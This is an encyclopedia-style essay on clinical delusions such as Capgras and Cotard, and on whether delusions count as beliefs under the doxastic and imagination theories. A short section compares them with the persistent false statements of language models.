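# Clinical delusions, irrational belief and the false statements of language models

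## What delusions, confabulations and model hallucinations are

Delusions are a symptom of several psychiatric and neurological conditions, including schizophrenia, dementia, severe depression and brain injury. A person with a delusion holds a claim with conviction, on poor grounds, and keeps it despite strong evidence against it. Most psychiatrists and psychologists treat delusions as faulty beliefs, but some philosophers doubt that they are beliefs. A similar doubt arises about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They sometimes produce fluent false statements and defend them when a user objects, but these statements may not express beliefs.

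The Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor has replaced someone close to you. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a Brazilian man of 30 who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. Over the next year he made remarkable progress in regaining his speech and intelligence, and a short test of his mental state showed no obvious deficits. Yet he insisted that his father was an impostor. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor," he said. Asked about the man's motive, he was puzzled too, but guessed that his real father had hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. He had a weaker delusion of the same kind about his mother. On the telephone he accepted both of them as his parents. The Capgras delusion is rare, and most reports describe a single patient, but according to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional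 large Capgras delusion case series* it has been central to theories of delusion.

The Cotard delusion is the conviction that one is dead or has no body. McKay and Cipolotti's *Attributional style in a case of Cotard delusion* (2007) describes LU, a 24-year-old woman who said she was dead. Doctors were assessing her severe epilepsy, which a viral brain infection had caused. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), she said she had died about two weeks earlier, around the time of her admission. She was in tears and anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven. She did not know how she had died, but suggested it might have been the flu.

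Delusions of persecution are much more common and often much less strange. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay describe a patient who was sure that her neighbour meant to harm her. When asked when she had last known this, she said the neighbour had walked in front of her and jingled her keys on purpose to provoke her. Neighbours do sometimes mean harm, but it is odd to believe so on evidence as weak as jingling keys.

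### How psychiatrists define delusion

Most discussions of delusion start from the glossary of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses, which gives the same definition in its fourth and fifth editions. A delusion is "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person holds firmly even though almost everyone else disagrees and the proof against it is plain. Beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith, do not count. A value judgment counts only when it is too extreme to be credible.

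Max Coltheart, a cognitive scientist, put five questions to this definition in 2007:

1. Could a true belief be a delusion, if the person had no good reason for holding it?
2. Does a delusion have to be a belief, or might it be something the person imagines and mistakes for a belief?
3. Does every delusion rest on an inference?
4. What about delusions that do not concern external reality, such as the conviction that someone else puts thoughts into one's head?
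5. Could everyone in a community share a delusion?

A delusion can be true. Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist and philosopher, observed that delusional jealousy stays a delusion even when the patient's spouse really is unfaithful, sometimes because the delusion drove the spouse to it. Coltheart and colleagues, who quote him, add that some delusions are impossible to refute in practice. It is hard to think what would count against the claim that an invisible agent controls one's every move, for example. People have also mistaken entirely appropriate concerns for delusions, as they did at first when Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general, spoke about corruption in the White House. So it seems better to define delusions by how a person holds a claim and on what grounds, not by whether the claim is true.

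The section of DSM-5 on psychotic disorders moves in that direction by defining delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). This definition no longer requires a delusion to be false or based on inference. Even "fixed" is too strong for some patients, since, as Coltheart and colleagues note, conviction can rise and fall, and a patient may alternate between avowing the delusion and disbelieving it. Every revision has kept the word "belief", although philosophers contest it more than any other word in the definition. The neutral term *delusional state* refers to whatever mental state carries the content of a delusion, whether or not that state is a belief.

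### Types of delusion

A monothematic delusion is confined to one theme, and the person's other beliefs are ordinary. Capgras and Cotard delusions are usually monothematic, as is mirrored-self misidentification, in which patients take their own reflection for a stranger although they still understand how mirrors work. Polythematic delusions cover several themes, which may or may not be connected. Daniel Schreber, a German judge, was convinced that he had the plague, that his brain was softening and that divine forces were preparing him for a sexual union with God that would produce a new human race. The mathematician John Nash said that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that he was the left foot of God on Earth.

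Delusions also differ in how much they affect the rest of a person's thought and conduct. A *circumscribed* delusion has little effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife but shows no concern for her and does not look for her. An *elaborated* delusion leads to other, related beliefs. For example, a woman with Capgras delusion may decide that the man impersonating her husband intends harm and is waiting for his chance. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated, though the woman's delusion is both monothematic and elaborated. Circumscribed delusions are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that delusions are beliefs, because one would expect a man who really believed that a stranger had replaced his wife to be concerned.

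### Hallucination, delusion and confabulation

A hallucination is a false perception. LU had several as well as her delusion. The part of her case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *On testing the dead* (2006) lists disco music that nobody was playing, running water on her left forearm and walls that moved. A person can feel water that isn't there without believing it is there. Many patients with Lewy body dementia, a degenerative brain disease, have vivid visual hallucinations and correctly attribute them to the disease. A delusion involves a claim that the person maintains, as LU maintained that she was dead.

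Confabulation, in the clinical sense, is a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive, typically where memory or self-knowledge fails. Clinicians first used the word for false memories in patients with damaged memory. A standard example is an amnesic patient who has spent the week on a ward but sincerely describes going to the office yesterday. Writers now use the word more widely. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran reported on a woman, FD, who could not move her left arm or get about without a wheelchair after a stroke. When he asked whether she could walk and do two-handed tasks such as clapping, she said she could.

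These categories overlap. FD's denial of her paralysis is called anosognosia, and some researchers count it as a delusion. Coltheart and colleagues remark that one could equally regard confabulations as delusional beliefs about one's past. Delusion and confabulation can also occur in the same patient, as they did in DS. He had been convinced for two years that his father was an impostor when the researchers met him, but he came up with the story about the hired man who paid the bills when they asked him a question he had no answer to.

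### How a language model produces a false statement

Engineers call a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a language model a *hallucination*. The term is imprecise, since a model answering a typed question perceives nothing, and people disagree about whether the word is suitable.

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, often many billions of numbers, which developers set by training. A training program runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Further training, on practice tasks and on people's ratings of answers, makes the model a usable assistant.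 After that the weights normally stay the same. The *context*, which is the model's input text, changes from one conversation to the next. It consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the reply so far.

To write a reply, the computer runs the function on the context, picks a token according to the probabilities (a step called *sampling*), adds it to the context and runs the function again. Suppose a user asks where a minor novelist was born, and the reply so far is "She was born in". If the training text named her birthplace often, the right town may have a probability of 95 per cent. If the training text hardly mentioned her, the probability may be scattered over dozens of towns, with none above 10 per cent. Sampling picks a town either way, and the finished sentence has the same grammar and confident tone. If the town is wrong, the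 next sentences may well describe a childhood there, because the finished sentence is now part of the context. Developers train models to say when they do not know, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they will.

The same holds for longer explanations. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models two technical jobs, tuning a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. When the models had little information about what was driving the results, their changes often worked but their explanations of why were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points in favour of the changes. When the causes were easier to observe, the models often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, a gap of 30 points in favour of the diagnoses. The explanations were equally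 coherent in both cases, so a reader cannot tell the true ones from the false ones by their coherence. The paper acknowledges that two engineering tasks are limited evidence, but the finding is what one would expect from the way models generate text.

Many of a language model's false statements disappear when the user asks again. Others persist, and the model repeats them or produces new arguments for them when challenged. Such a *persistent false assertion* resembles a delusion more closely than a single error about someone's birthplace does. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) discusses a different phenomenon, the delusions that users develop while talking to chatbots.

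### What a belief is supposed to do

There is no generally accepted definition of belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers agree that people form and revise beliefs on the basis of evidence, and that beliefs lead people to act when they have the right desires. Philosophers writing on delusion usually add that a belief fits with the rest of what a person believes. For example, someone who believes that a shop closes at six will change her mind if she sees a sign giving the closing time as eight. Until then, she will infer that there is no point in going at seven, and if she needs milk, she will hurry there at half past five. Delusional states seem not to fully meet any of these conditions.

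*Evidence-responsiveness* is the tendency of a state to weaken or disappear when its holder meets evidence against it. DS had kept his delusion for two years when his father tried to trick him out of it. He walked into his son's room, announced that the impostor was now in China and introduced himself as the real father. DS accepted this for a while and told the researchers that the man who looked so much like his father had gone, but a week later he was claiming that the impostor had come back. The story that briefly persuaded him assumed that the delusion was true. It is disputed how general this resistance to evidence is. The philosopher Carolina Flores argues that people with delusions keep the capacity to respond to evidence, but that other factors, such as motives, get in its way.

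*Integration*, the fit between a state and the rest of what its holder believes, infers and feels, can break down within a single conversation. One woman told an interviewer that her husband had died and been cremated four years earlier, and also that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe an 88-year-old man with severe depression who told his doctors that he was dead, that he was in the morgue and would soon go to the crematorium, and that he had no bones left because they had already gone through the fire. He was delirious at times, which might explain much of his confusion, but even in his more lucid periods he remained convinced that he was dead.

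Some patients assert a delusion but act as if it were false, a pattern called *double bookkeeping*. Capgras patients may worry about a missing relative and still be cooperative, even flirtatious, with the supposed impostor. People who claim to be Napoleon seldom try to contact their troops. But the pattern is far from universal. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes a man of 84 who demanded his wife's identity card, threatened to report her to the police and broke down the bathroom door after she locked herself inside. Some Cotard patients stop eating and washing.

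The record is mixed, and whether a state that fails these tests is still a belief depends partly on how strict the tests should be. *Doxasticism* (from the Greek *doxa*, opinion) is the view that delusions are beliefs, though very poor ones. *Non-doxasticism* is the view that at least some of them are something else. Doxasticists can point out that healthy people also cling to superstitions, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they profess, so a strict standard would disqualify much of what everyone calls belief. A few philosophers accept a standard nearly that strict because they think belief requires rationality. Non-doxasticists worry that if the standard is loose enough to admit every delusion, the word "belief" may mean very little.

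The choice of a standard for belief matters more when it is also applied to language models. If LU believed that she was dead, then we cannot conclude that a model does not believe a false statement just because the statement resists evidence or conflicts with everything else the model produces. If those failures mean that LU did not believe she was dead, they should also mean that the model does not believe its statement, and we need another name for what it is doing when it defends the wrong birthplace.

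## The view that delusions are irrational beliefs

Philosophers with the strictest standard for belief think that only a largely rational creature can have beliefs at all. We work out other people's beliefs from what they say and do, and we can do this only because beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together in a sensible way. When a man takes an umbrella on his way out, we conclude that he expects rain, because we assume that he wants to stay dry and knows what umbrellas are for. If he picked up household objects at random, we could not infer anything about his beliefs from the umbrella.

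The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this assumption a condition of having beliefs. Under his *principle of charity*, anyone interpreting a person must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in the person's beliefs, desires and behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's version, you predict what someone will do by working out what a perfectly rational creature in her position would believe and want, and expecting her to act accordingly. Real people are not perfectly rational, so Dennett compares their beliefs to a pattern still visible through noise, which disappears if they are too irrational. When people are not rational, he wrote, "the cases defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire". Both quotations appear in a chapter by Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham who thinks the rationality requirement is mistaken.

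Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, gives an everyday example of someone who fails to meet the requirement. Suppose a friend tells you that Paula dislikes wine, and his only evidence is that he once saw her drink a glass of punch. Later he mentions that she is going to a wine-tasting class and that he has bought three bottles of wine for her dinner party. You would start to wonder whether he really thinks Paula dislikes wine. He has poor evidence for the claim (a failure of *epistemic* rationality), it clashes with something else he thinks (*procedural* rationality), and he acts as if it were false (*agential* rationality). Delusions often have the same faults, so if belief requires rationality, many delusions are not beliefs.

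Davidson and Dennett had to leave some room for irrationality, since people are often irrational. Davidson did this by dividing the mind. On his account, a self-deceived person believes something painful in one part of her mind and its comforting opposite in another, and each part is rational enough on its own. Noordhof's *Delusion and Doxasticism* (2024) points out that this could work for some stroke patients who deny their paralysis, since they have an obvious motive for thinking that nothing is wrong. But few people want to believe that they are dead or that their father is an impostor, so the solution does not naturally extend to the Cotard and Capgras delusions.

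Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement, *minimal rationality*, on which a believer need only take "some, but not necessarily all, of those actions that are apparently appropriate" to her beliefs and desires. A woman who fails to connect two facts stored in her long-term memory still believes both of them. Most delusions would probably meet this requirement, because most patients do at least something that fits what they say. But "some" is vague, and the same vagueness causes trouble for Bortolotti.

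### Bortolotti's comparison with ordinary beliefs

Bortolotti first objects that the rationality requirement makes patients harder to understand. One man said that he had a full-scale nuclear reactor inside him. An interpreter reluctant to ascribe such an irrational belief might decide that he only meant he felt something was wrong with him. But he worried about the reactor and was frustrated that other people did not believe him. Neither reaction makes much sense if the reactor was a figure of speech. Bortolotti also describes a woman who said that she was forever giving birth to Messiahs. Perhaps she only meant that she was willing to if God asked her. But she felt privileged, as someone might who believed she had already done so. In both cases the irrational belief explains the person's feelings better than the more rational interpretation does.

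These cases are evidence against reading delusions as metaphors, but weaker evidence against the view that the man vividly imagined a reactor, because imagination can also produce strong feelings.

She makes her main argument in her book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, where she takes the three kinds of rationality in turn and looks for ordinary beliefs that fail in the same way as delusions. Barrett and Wright (2015) set out the examples chapter by chapter in a review of the book.

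Examples of procedural irrationality include superstition, mistakes about probability and arbitrary reversals of preference. In a typical reversal, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Superstition is closer to delusion than the other two. A footballer may be convinced that his lucky socks win matches while knowing that socks have no influence on how the other team plays.

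Delusions look worst when judged by epistemic rationality, but ordinary beliefs also do badly by that standard. Racial prejudice persists despite many counterexamples. Most people have flattering opinions of themselves that have little support and hold up well against bad news. Psychologists call these opinions *positive illusions*. Bortolotti's *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) mentions the scientist who dismisses evidence against her own theory but takes the same sort of evidence seriously when it counts against a rival's.

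The examples of failures of agential rationality are hypocrisy and what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls *aliefs*, automatic reactions that conflict with what a person thinks. Someone may tremble on a glass walkway that she knows is safe, and many people sincerely hold moral principles but do very little to act on them.

Bortolotti concludes that delusions are irrational "in roughly the same way" as other beliefs, though usually to a greater extent or in more respects at once. Anyone who argues that delusions are not beliefs because they are irrational must therefore say the same of prejudices and superstitions, or apply a double standard.

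Having all of these faults together does not distinguish delusions from ordinary beliefs, because some ordinary beliefs have them all too. According to *What Makes Delusions Pathological* (2017), superstitions tend to be incoherent, resistant to evidence and at odds with behaviour, just as persecutory delusions are. For example, a footballer who believes in lucky socks acts against that belief by continuing to train.

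A more serious problem is that some philosophers accept the consequence. Maura Tumulty is tempted to deny full belief status to delusions and everyday irrational thoughts alike. Neil Van Leeuwen, Richard Dub and Anna Ichino argue that religious or superstitious attitudes are not beliefs either. Philosophers who apply the same strict standard throughout can't be accused of a double standard. But their position fits poorly with how we use the word "belief", which covers whatever general picture of the world a person acts on. If a landlord turns away tenants because of a prejudice about their race, it would be strange to say that he does not believe what he thinks about them, however bad his reasons are.

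Bortolotti's argument also means that she needs another way to say what is wrong with delusions. Dominic Murphy (2012), in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, agrees with her that her opponents set the standard for belief too high. He suggests that we call a belief a delusion when our ordinary understanding of people cannot explain how anyone came to hold it. Bortolotti replies that delusions of jealousy and persecution are often easy to understand. She thinks delusions differ from other irrational beliefs mostly in how badly they affect a person's wellbeing and social life. Other doxasticists think that irrationality does set delusions apart. According to the chapter *Delusion and Rationality*, delusions are beliefs, but abnormally irrational ones. So a doxasticist can deny that delusions and ordinary irrational beliefs differ only in degree.

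### What modest doxasticism requires of a belief

Bortolotti calls her position *modest doxasticism*. She does not think that just any state counts as a belief. As Noordhof summarises her book, a belief must meet four conditions:

1. It has some inferential links with the person's other mental states.
2. It is sensitive to evidence, though the person need not respond to the evidence as she should.
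3. It has some effect on behaviour.
4. The person can ascribe it to herself, report it and defend it with reasons to some extent.

The fourth condition applies only to the kind of belief that people deliberate about. Bortolotti accepts that a dog chasing a squirrel up an oak tree has beliefs about the squirrel, even though the dog cannot defend them.

The common element in these conditions is *endorsement*. A person endorses a claim when she commits herself to its truth, which she normally shows by reporting it with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it. According to Bortolotti, patients endorse most delusions, but some symptoms lack endorsement. In *thought insertion*, patients find thoughts in their minds that seem to belong to somebody else. If a patient does not endorse the inserted thought, Bortolotti says, it is not her belief. Bortolotti treats poorly endorsed delusions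 as borderline cases, and allows that advanced dementia can damage memory so much that talk of "not-quite-beliefs" becomes useful.

She is more generous to patients who do not act on their delusions. A woman in hospital may suspect that the nurses are poisoning her but eat the food they bring. Bortolotti holds that the woman still believes they are poisoning her. *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions* (Miyazono and Bortolotti 2014) offers an explanation. A belief leads to action only when the person is also motivated to act, and schizophrenia often damages motivation. Patients may be depressed or emotionally flat, or may doubt that they can carry anything through. They may also be isolated, with nobody to support what they want to do. Some delusions are also impossible to act on fully. A person with the Cotard delusion can lie still and refuse to eat, but cannot behave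 as a dead person does.

This explanation is reasonable for many patients with schizophrenia. It is less helpful for someone like DS, the man who developed the Capgras delusion after a head injury, because brain injury does not always cause the same loss of motivation.

### Does it follow that delusions are beliefs?

Barrett and Wright find the comparison with ordinary beliefs highly persuasive, but they deny that it establishes doxasticism. They reduce the argument to the claim that delusions are beliefs because delusions are irrational and so are many everyday beliefs. They call this argument "plainly invalid". The same reasoning would show that cats are tables, because cats have four legs and so do many tables.

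They are right about those three lines. But the comparison does show that if irrationality does not stop a superstition from being a belief, it alone cannot stop a delusion from being one. That removes the main objection to doxasticism without giving any reason to accept it. Delusions might still be imaginings, for example, since nobody requires imaginings to be rational either.

Bortolotti had already given most of an answer in a 2011 paper replying to other critics. She did not claim to have refuted the alternatives, and wrote that she would "settle for a tie" with the proposal that delusions are more like perceptual illusions. She also gave a reason to think delusions are beliefs rather than imaginings. People who imagine that aliens are after them may feel frightened, but the fear wears off when the daydream or the film ends. People with persecutory delusions act as people do when they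 think a danger is real. They move house repeatedly, give up jobs and cut off their families, sometimes to protect them. They also argue for their delusions and draw further conclusions from them.

Miyazono and Bortolotti's paper adds five reasons for thinking that delusions are beliefs:

- Patients sincerely assert their delusions, and people do not usually assert what they merely imagine.
- Patients themselves regard their delusions as beliefs. A woman called LA-O, who denied that her left hand was hers, would surely have said that she believed it.
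- Psychiatrists, who know their patients well, describe delusions as beliefs.
- If LA-O had only imagined that the hand was someone else's, there would be nothing particularly pathological about her condition.
- Calling delusions beliefs helps to distinguish them from hallucinations, from strange speech caused by language disorders, and from obsessive thoughts that the patient recognises as strange.

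The authors say that further evidence could outweigh these reasons, which is about right. The first seems the strongest. The second is weaker because one rival theory holds that patients mistake their imaginings for beliefs, and on that theory LA-O would give the same answer. The third is not fully independent evidence, since psychiatrists learn from textbooks that define delusions as beliefs. Still, together with the way many patients behave, these reasons supply much of the positive case that Barrett and Wright wanted.

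Barrett and Wright also complain that Bortolotti defines neither delusion nor belief. In *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, she has since proposed that an interpreter calls a speaker's belief delusional when it seems central to the speaker's identity and the interpreter finds it implausible and unshakeable. But since this definition of delusion already uses the word "belief", it cannot help settle whether delusions are beliefs. She has deliberately avoided committing herself on what belief is, and compares it to Cinderella. There may never have been such a girl, but there are real people whose lives resemble hers, and there may be real psychological states that roughly match our ordinary idea of a belief.

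Bortolotti's four conditions may not exclude enough. Noordhof thinks they are too indefinite to tell us when we may ascribe a belief. Consider a child who is pretending to be an elephant. She draws inferences within the game, responds to some facts about it, acts on what she imagines and can explain why she has her arm to her nose. She fails only the endorsement condition, since she does not think that she is an elephant, so that condition alone has to distinguish her pretence from belief. Endorsement is supposed to show in conviction, reasons and action, but the woman who eats the nurses' food shows it mainly in what she says, and her reasons may be poor. If that is enough, sincere assertion comes close to being all that belief requires. If it isn't, Bortolotti needs to say how much more the woman would have to do.

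Bortolotti's conditions exclude inserted thoughts and ordinary pretending, but they are much less helpful with the disputed cases, where a patient sincerely says one thing and does another. She could fairly answer that our everyday concept of belief is no more precise. But then the everyday concept may not be able to settle the dispute.

Bongiorno thinks her defence lacks an account of how people come to have beliefs. He tries out the *Spinozan theory*, which holds that we automatically believe every claim that enters our minds and reject it only afterwards, with effort. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and then learned whether each was true or false. When a second task distracted them, they became worse at remembering that the false definitions were false, but no worse at remembering that the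 true ones were true. If the theory is right, we should expect people to have badly supported and inconsistent beliefs, and delusions are no exception.

But other researchers ran similar experiments and got very different results, and Bongiorno himself does not claim that the theory is true. The theory would also make it very easy to believe something. A doctor who hears a patient say that he is dead would have to believe it too, at least until she made the effort to reject it.

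### Noordhof on context and excuses

Noordhof gives a more definite account, in which the central role of beliefs is to combine with desires to produce action. If a woman wants tea more than anything else and believes that boiling some water is the way to get it, she will boil it. Merely imagining that boiling water leads to tea would not have the same effect.

The philosopher David Velleman objected that imagination sometimes moves people to act in the same way. Children pretending to be elephants imagine that they have sucked up water through their trunks and that blowing will spray it. They want to spray somebody, so they blow. Noordhof replies that this lasts only as long as the game does. Even during a game, most of the children's beliefs still have their usual effects. For example, children who pretend that a lump of playdough is a pie are surprised if someone really tries to eat it.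 He therefore defines belief as the most *context-insensitive* state that moves people to act in this way, meaning the one that does so across the widest range of situations.

Noordhof does allow for limits in the form of *excusing conditions*, which are circumstances that stop a belief from having its usual effects without showing that the belief is absent. Suppose you believe that a gun is unloaded, and someone offers you £5 to point it at your head and pull the trigger. You would probably refuse. You may still believe that the gun is unloaded, but £5 is not much money and you could die if you are wrong. Distraction can also stop a belief from having its usual effects. You might know that Isabel betrays every secret and still confide in her because her charm distracts you.

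Noordhof's definition of belief does not require a proper response to evidence. He gives several reasons why a belief might go on guiding action without evidence. For instance, a claim may strike a person as obvious, she may remember establishing it but forget how, or she may find it unacceptable to think that a political opinion of hers is false. A delusion that resists evidence is, if anything, more stable than an ordinary belief, and Noordhof sees no reason why extra stability should disqualify it as a belief.

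He then argues that people with delusions often have good excuses. In the Capgras delusion, the supposed impostor looks wrong to the patient but sounds right. DS's parents, for example, sounded right on the telephone. Everyone the patient trusts denies that there is an impostor. The idea is also so disruptive to daily life that the patient has a motive not to dwell on it. These reasons could stop him from searching for the missing person or working out the consequences, even if he believed the delusion.

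Noordhof adds that critics overstate the failures. One patient thought his wife was a former colleague he disliked. He was willing to leave hospital and let her look after him, which seems puzzling. But when she tried to kiss him, he brandished his walking stick, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have been happy about another woman kissing him. He had thought through at least one consequence of his delusion quite carefully.

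The main objection to this account is that the excuses could explain away any evidence that the patient lacks the belief. Noordhof accepts that a delusional belief "need never play the expected functional role" if the patient is always in circumstances that excuse it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks many delusions are only partly beliefs, insists that a state is a belief only if it actually plays that role in the person who has it. If a man never does anything we would expect of someone who believed his wife was an impostor, it is hard to see why we should say he believes it but always has an excuse, rather than that he does not believe it.

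Noordhof can reply that one could not rescue imaginings so easily, because they would need many more excuses, of more kinds. This is a sensible test, but nobody has counted the excuses that a typical delusion needs. The comparison might also count against classing the delusion as a belief. If a man says that his wife is an impostor but eats, jokes and goes home with her, the state that guides him in most situations seems to be the ordinary belief that she is his wife.

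Noordhof defends *weak doxasticism*, which allows that some delusions may involve states other than belief. He also says that a patient may sometimes lose the belief and regain it, but he admits that it is not straightforward to identify when the belief is missing. His definition is clearer than Bortolotti's conditions, but this difficulty may make it just as hard to apply to the most puzzling patients.

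### Miyazono on malfunctioning beliefs

Miyazono (2013), in *Delusions as Malfunctioning Beliefs*, denies that a mental state must play the causal role of a belief, with the causes and effects beliefs normally have, in order to be a belief. This requirement is a premise of what he calls the argument from causal role, which concludes that many delusions are not beliefs because they do not play that role. Bortolotti and Noordhof mostly respond that delusions play more of the role than critics admit, or that something prevents them from playing it. Miyazono can accept that delusions often fail to play it at all.

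He compares beliefs to hearts. A heart in cardiac arrest doesn't pump blood, but it is still a heart because pumping blood is what it is supposed to do. In the same way, a belief is supposed to respond to evidence and guide action, so a delusion that does neither is still a belief, but a malfunctioning one. Classifying things by their proper function like this is known as *teleo-functionalism*.

Miyazono explains the word "supposed" in terms of evolution. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors to survive. Individual beliefs did not evolve, but the mechanisms that produce them did, such as perception. So did the mechanisms that use beliefs to control behaviour. According to *Delusions & Beliefs*, a reply to the 2019 book in which Miyazono develops the account, he holds that the same mechanisms produce and use delusions, but malfunction when they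 do so.

This account is attractive partly because it explains what is wrong with delusions, which Bortolotti's comparison with ordinary beliefs does not. Miyazono holds that delusions are pathological because they are harmful and involve a malfunction. Bortolotti (2022) praises him for defending this idea more clearly than earlier writers, many of whom had assumed something like it.

The chief difficulty is telling what has malfunctioned. A surgeon can recognise a stopped heart by its shape and its place in the chest, but a delusional state has no comparable identifying features. If a patient says that his father is an impostor but does nothing about it, his state might be a malfunctioning belief, an imagining that is working normally, or a malfunctioning imagining that has acquired some features of a belief. Noordhof argues that Miyazono must show that the mechanism behind the delusion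 is the one that evolved to produce beliefs.

Miyazono and Bortolotti note that cognitive scientists who study how delusions form generally assume that delusions come from the mechanisms that produce beliefs. But this assumption is not evidence, and Miyazono's account could easily count against doxasticism. If researchers found that delusions came from a fault in the mechanisms of imagination, Miyazono's reasoning would make them malfunctioning imaginings rather than beliefs.

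*Delusions & Beliefs* raises the separate objection that evolution does not always favour the truth. People are quick to see spiders and snakes as dangerous, even where most of them are harmless. Flattering illusions about oneself may help people to recover from illness or get on with others. A mechanism that produces such illusions might be working as evolution shaped it, even though the beliefs are false and badly supported. So a biological malfunction is not the same as a failure to believe what the evidence supports, and we normally mean the second when we call a belief bad.

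Miyazono could reply that he only set out to say what delusions are and why they are pathological. *Delusions & Beliefs* proposes to keep his account and add the standard that every belief is an attempt at knowledge. On this view, LU's conviction that she was dead counts as a belief because she took herself to know it. It was a very bad belief because the faults that produced it also kept it from being knowledge.

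## The view that delusions are imaginings, acceptances or empty speech

On Miyazono's account, delusions are beliefs only if they come from the mechanisms that produce beliefs. The philosopher Gregory Currie, working partly with the psychiatrist Jon Jureidini and the philosopher Ian Ravenscroft, thinks that delusions come from the imagination, and that patients mistake what they imagine for what they believe. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that patients may adopt a policy of reasoning from a delusion, for motives that have little to do with its truth. The psychiatrist German Berrios doubts that delusional reports mean anything.

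According to *The Ethics of Delusional Belief*, most non-doxasticists make some concession to doxasticism, for example by allowing that some delusions can be beliefs. In *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, Noordhof calls this moderate position *weak non-doxasticism* and proposes a sensible test for it. The state proposed in place of belief has to explain why a patient doesn't act on a delusion or think it through, and do so more naturally than belief plus excusing conditions would. Someone in that state should also still strike us as having a delusion.

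### Currie on imagination

Someone reading a novel in which the sea has flooded London can work out a good deal from the premise, such as that the Underground would be useless and people would need boats. She still believes that London is dry, but she doesn't feel that she is contradicting herself. Her belief stays in the background until she closes the book. If she held two conflicting beliefs, she would be under pressure to give one up. She also wouldn't cancel a trip to London, since people do not normally act on what they imagine.

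Currie explains these features by treating imagination as a re-creation of belief. An imagining has the same kind of content as a belief and leads to similar inferences. But it can arise without the usual causes of belief, and it lacks belief's usual connection with action.

Suppose a man looks at his wife and finds her strangely unfamiliar. On Currie's account, the experience prompts him to imagine that she is an impostor. Most people would be aware that they had produced this thought themselves. He isn't, so the thought seems to come from the world, as a belief based on perception does, and he concludes that he believes it. When he tells his doctor that his wife is an impostor, he is sincere but wrong about his own state of mind.

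In *What are delusions?*, López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro mention a patient whose interviewer asked whether he really believed what he was reporting. He replied, "What do you mean? Of course! I'm not inventing it!" If Currie is right, we should expect this answer from a patient who is inventing what he reports without knowing it.

The idea that self-monitoring can fail in this way comes from research on schizophrenia. The psychologist Chris Frith argued that the illness involves losing the sense of being the agent of one's own actions and thoughts. According to Metapsychology's review of *Recreative Minds*, a book by Currie and Ravenscroft, they use this idea to argue that people with schizophrenia have an excess of imagination and cannot distinguish it from belief, because the mechanisms that monitor their own acts of will have broken down. The reviewer found this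 the most puzzling part of the book. The account would also need some adjustment for DS, whose Capgras delusion followed a head injury. Brain damage might well disrupt self-monitoring, but someone would have to show that it did in his case.

Currie's theory works best for the circumscribed delusions that give doxasticists the most trouble. Doxasticists have to explain why a man would live calmly with someone he believes is an impostor. On Currie's theory, the man only imagines that the person is an impostor, and people don't usually act on what they imagine.

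The theory also offers an answer to a puzzle about self-knowledge. Some philosophers think that we find out what we believe by interpreting our own behaviour, much as we interpret other people's. *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination* (2019) points out that, if this were so, we would expect a Capgras patient who doesn't act on his delusion to deny that he believes it. In fact he regards it as a belief. Currie can explain this because, on his account, the patient judges by how the thought seems to arise rather than by his behaviour, and the thought doesn't seem to be his own doing.

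### Objections to Currie and his possible replies

On Currie's theory, the patient still has a false belief, because he wrongly thinks he believes that his wife is an impostor. We would expect this belief about his own mind to have consequences too. Noordhof asks why a man who thinks he believes this isn't worried about his wife, or about what the impostor might do to him. The conflict with his other beliefs also returns. The novel reader can tolerate the conflict between her thoughts because only one of them is a belief, but the patient takes both of his to be beliefs. He should therefore feel the same pressure to choose between them as someone who really had two conflicting beliefs. If the explanation is that he is too distracted to notice the conflict, a doxasticist can use it too.

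In a blog post, *Imagination and delusion*, the philosopher Neil Levy also argues that a person who takes herself to believe something normally does believe it, because she takes herself to. He allows for apparent exceptions, such as self-deception, but thinks Currie has to explain why delusions should be another.

Currie concedes that a patient who thinks he believes something is likely to end up believing it. So he could say that delusions start as imaginings and that some of them later become beliefs. This is plausible, and Bortolotti leaves room for it when she asks why a state could not start as an imagining and become a belief, or the reverse. But she also thinks that theories like Currie's complement doxasticism instead of replacing it, and she is right if most delusions that last for years have become beliefs.

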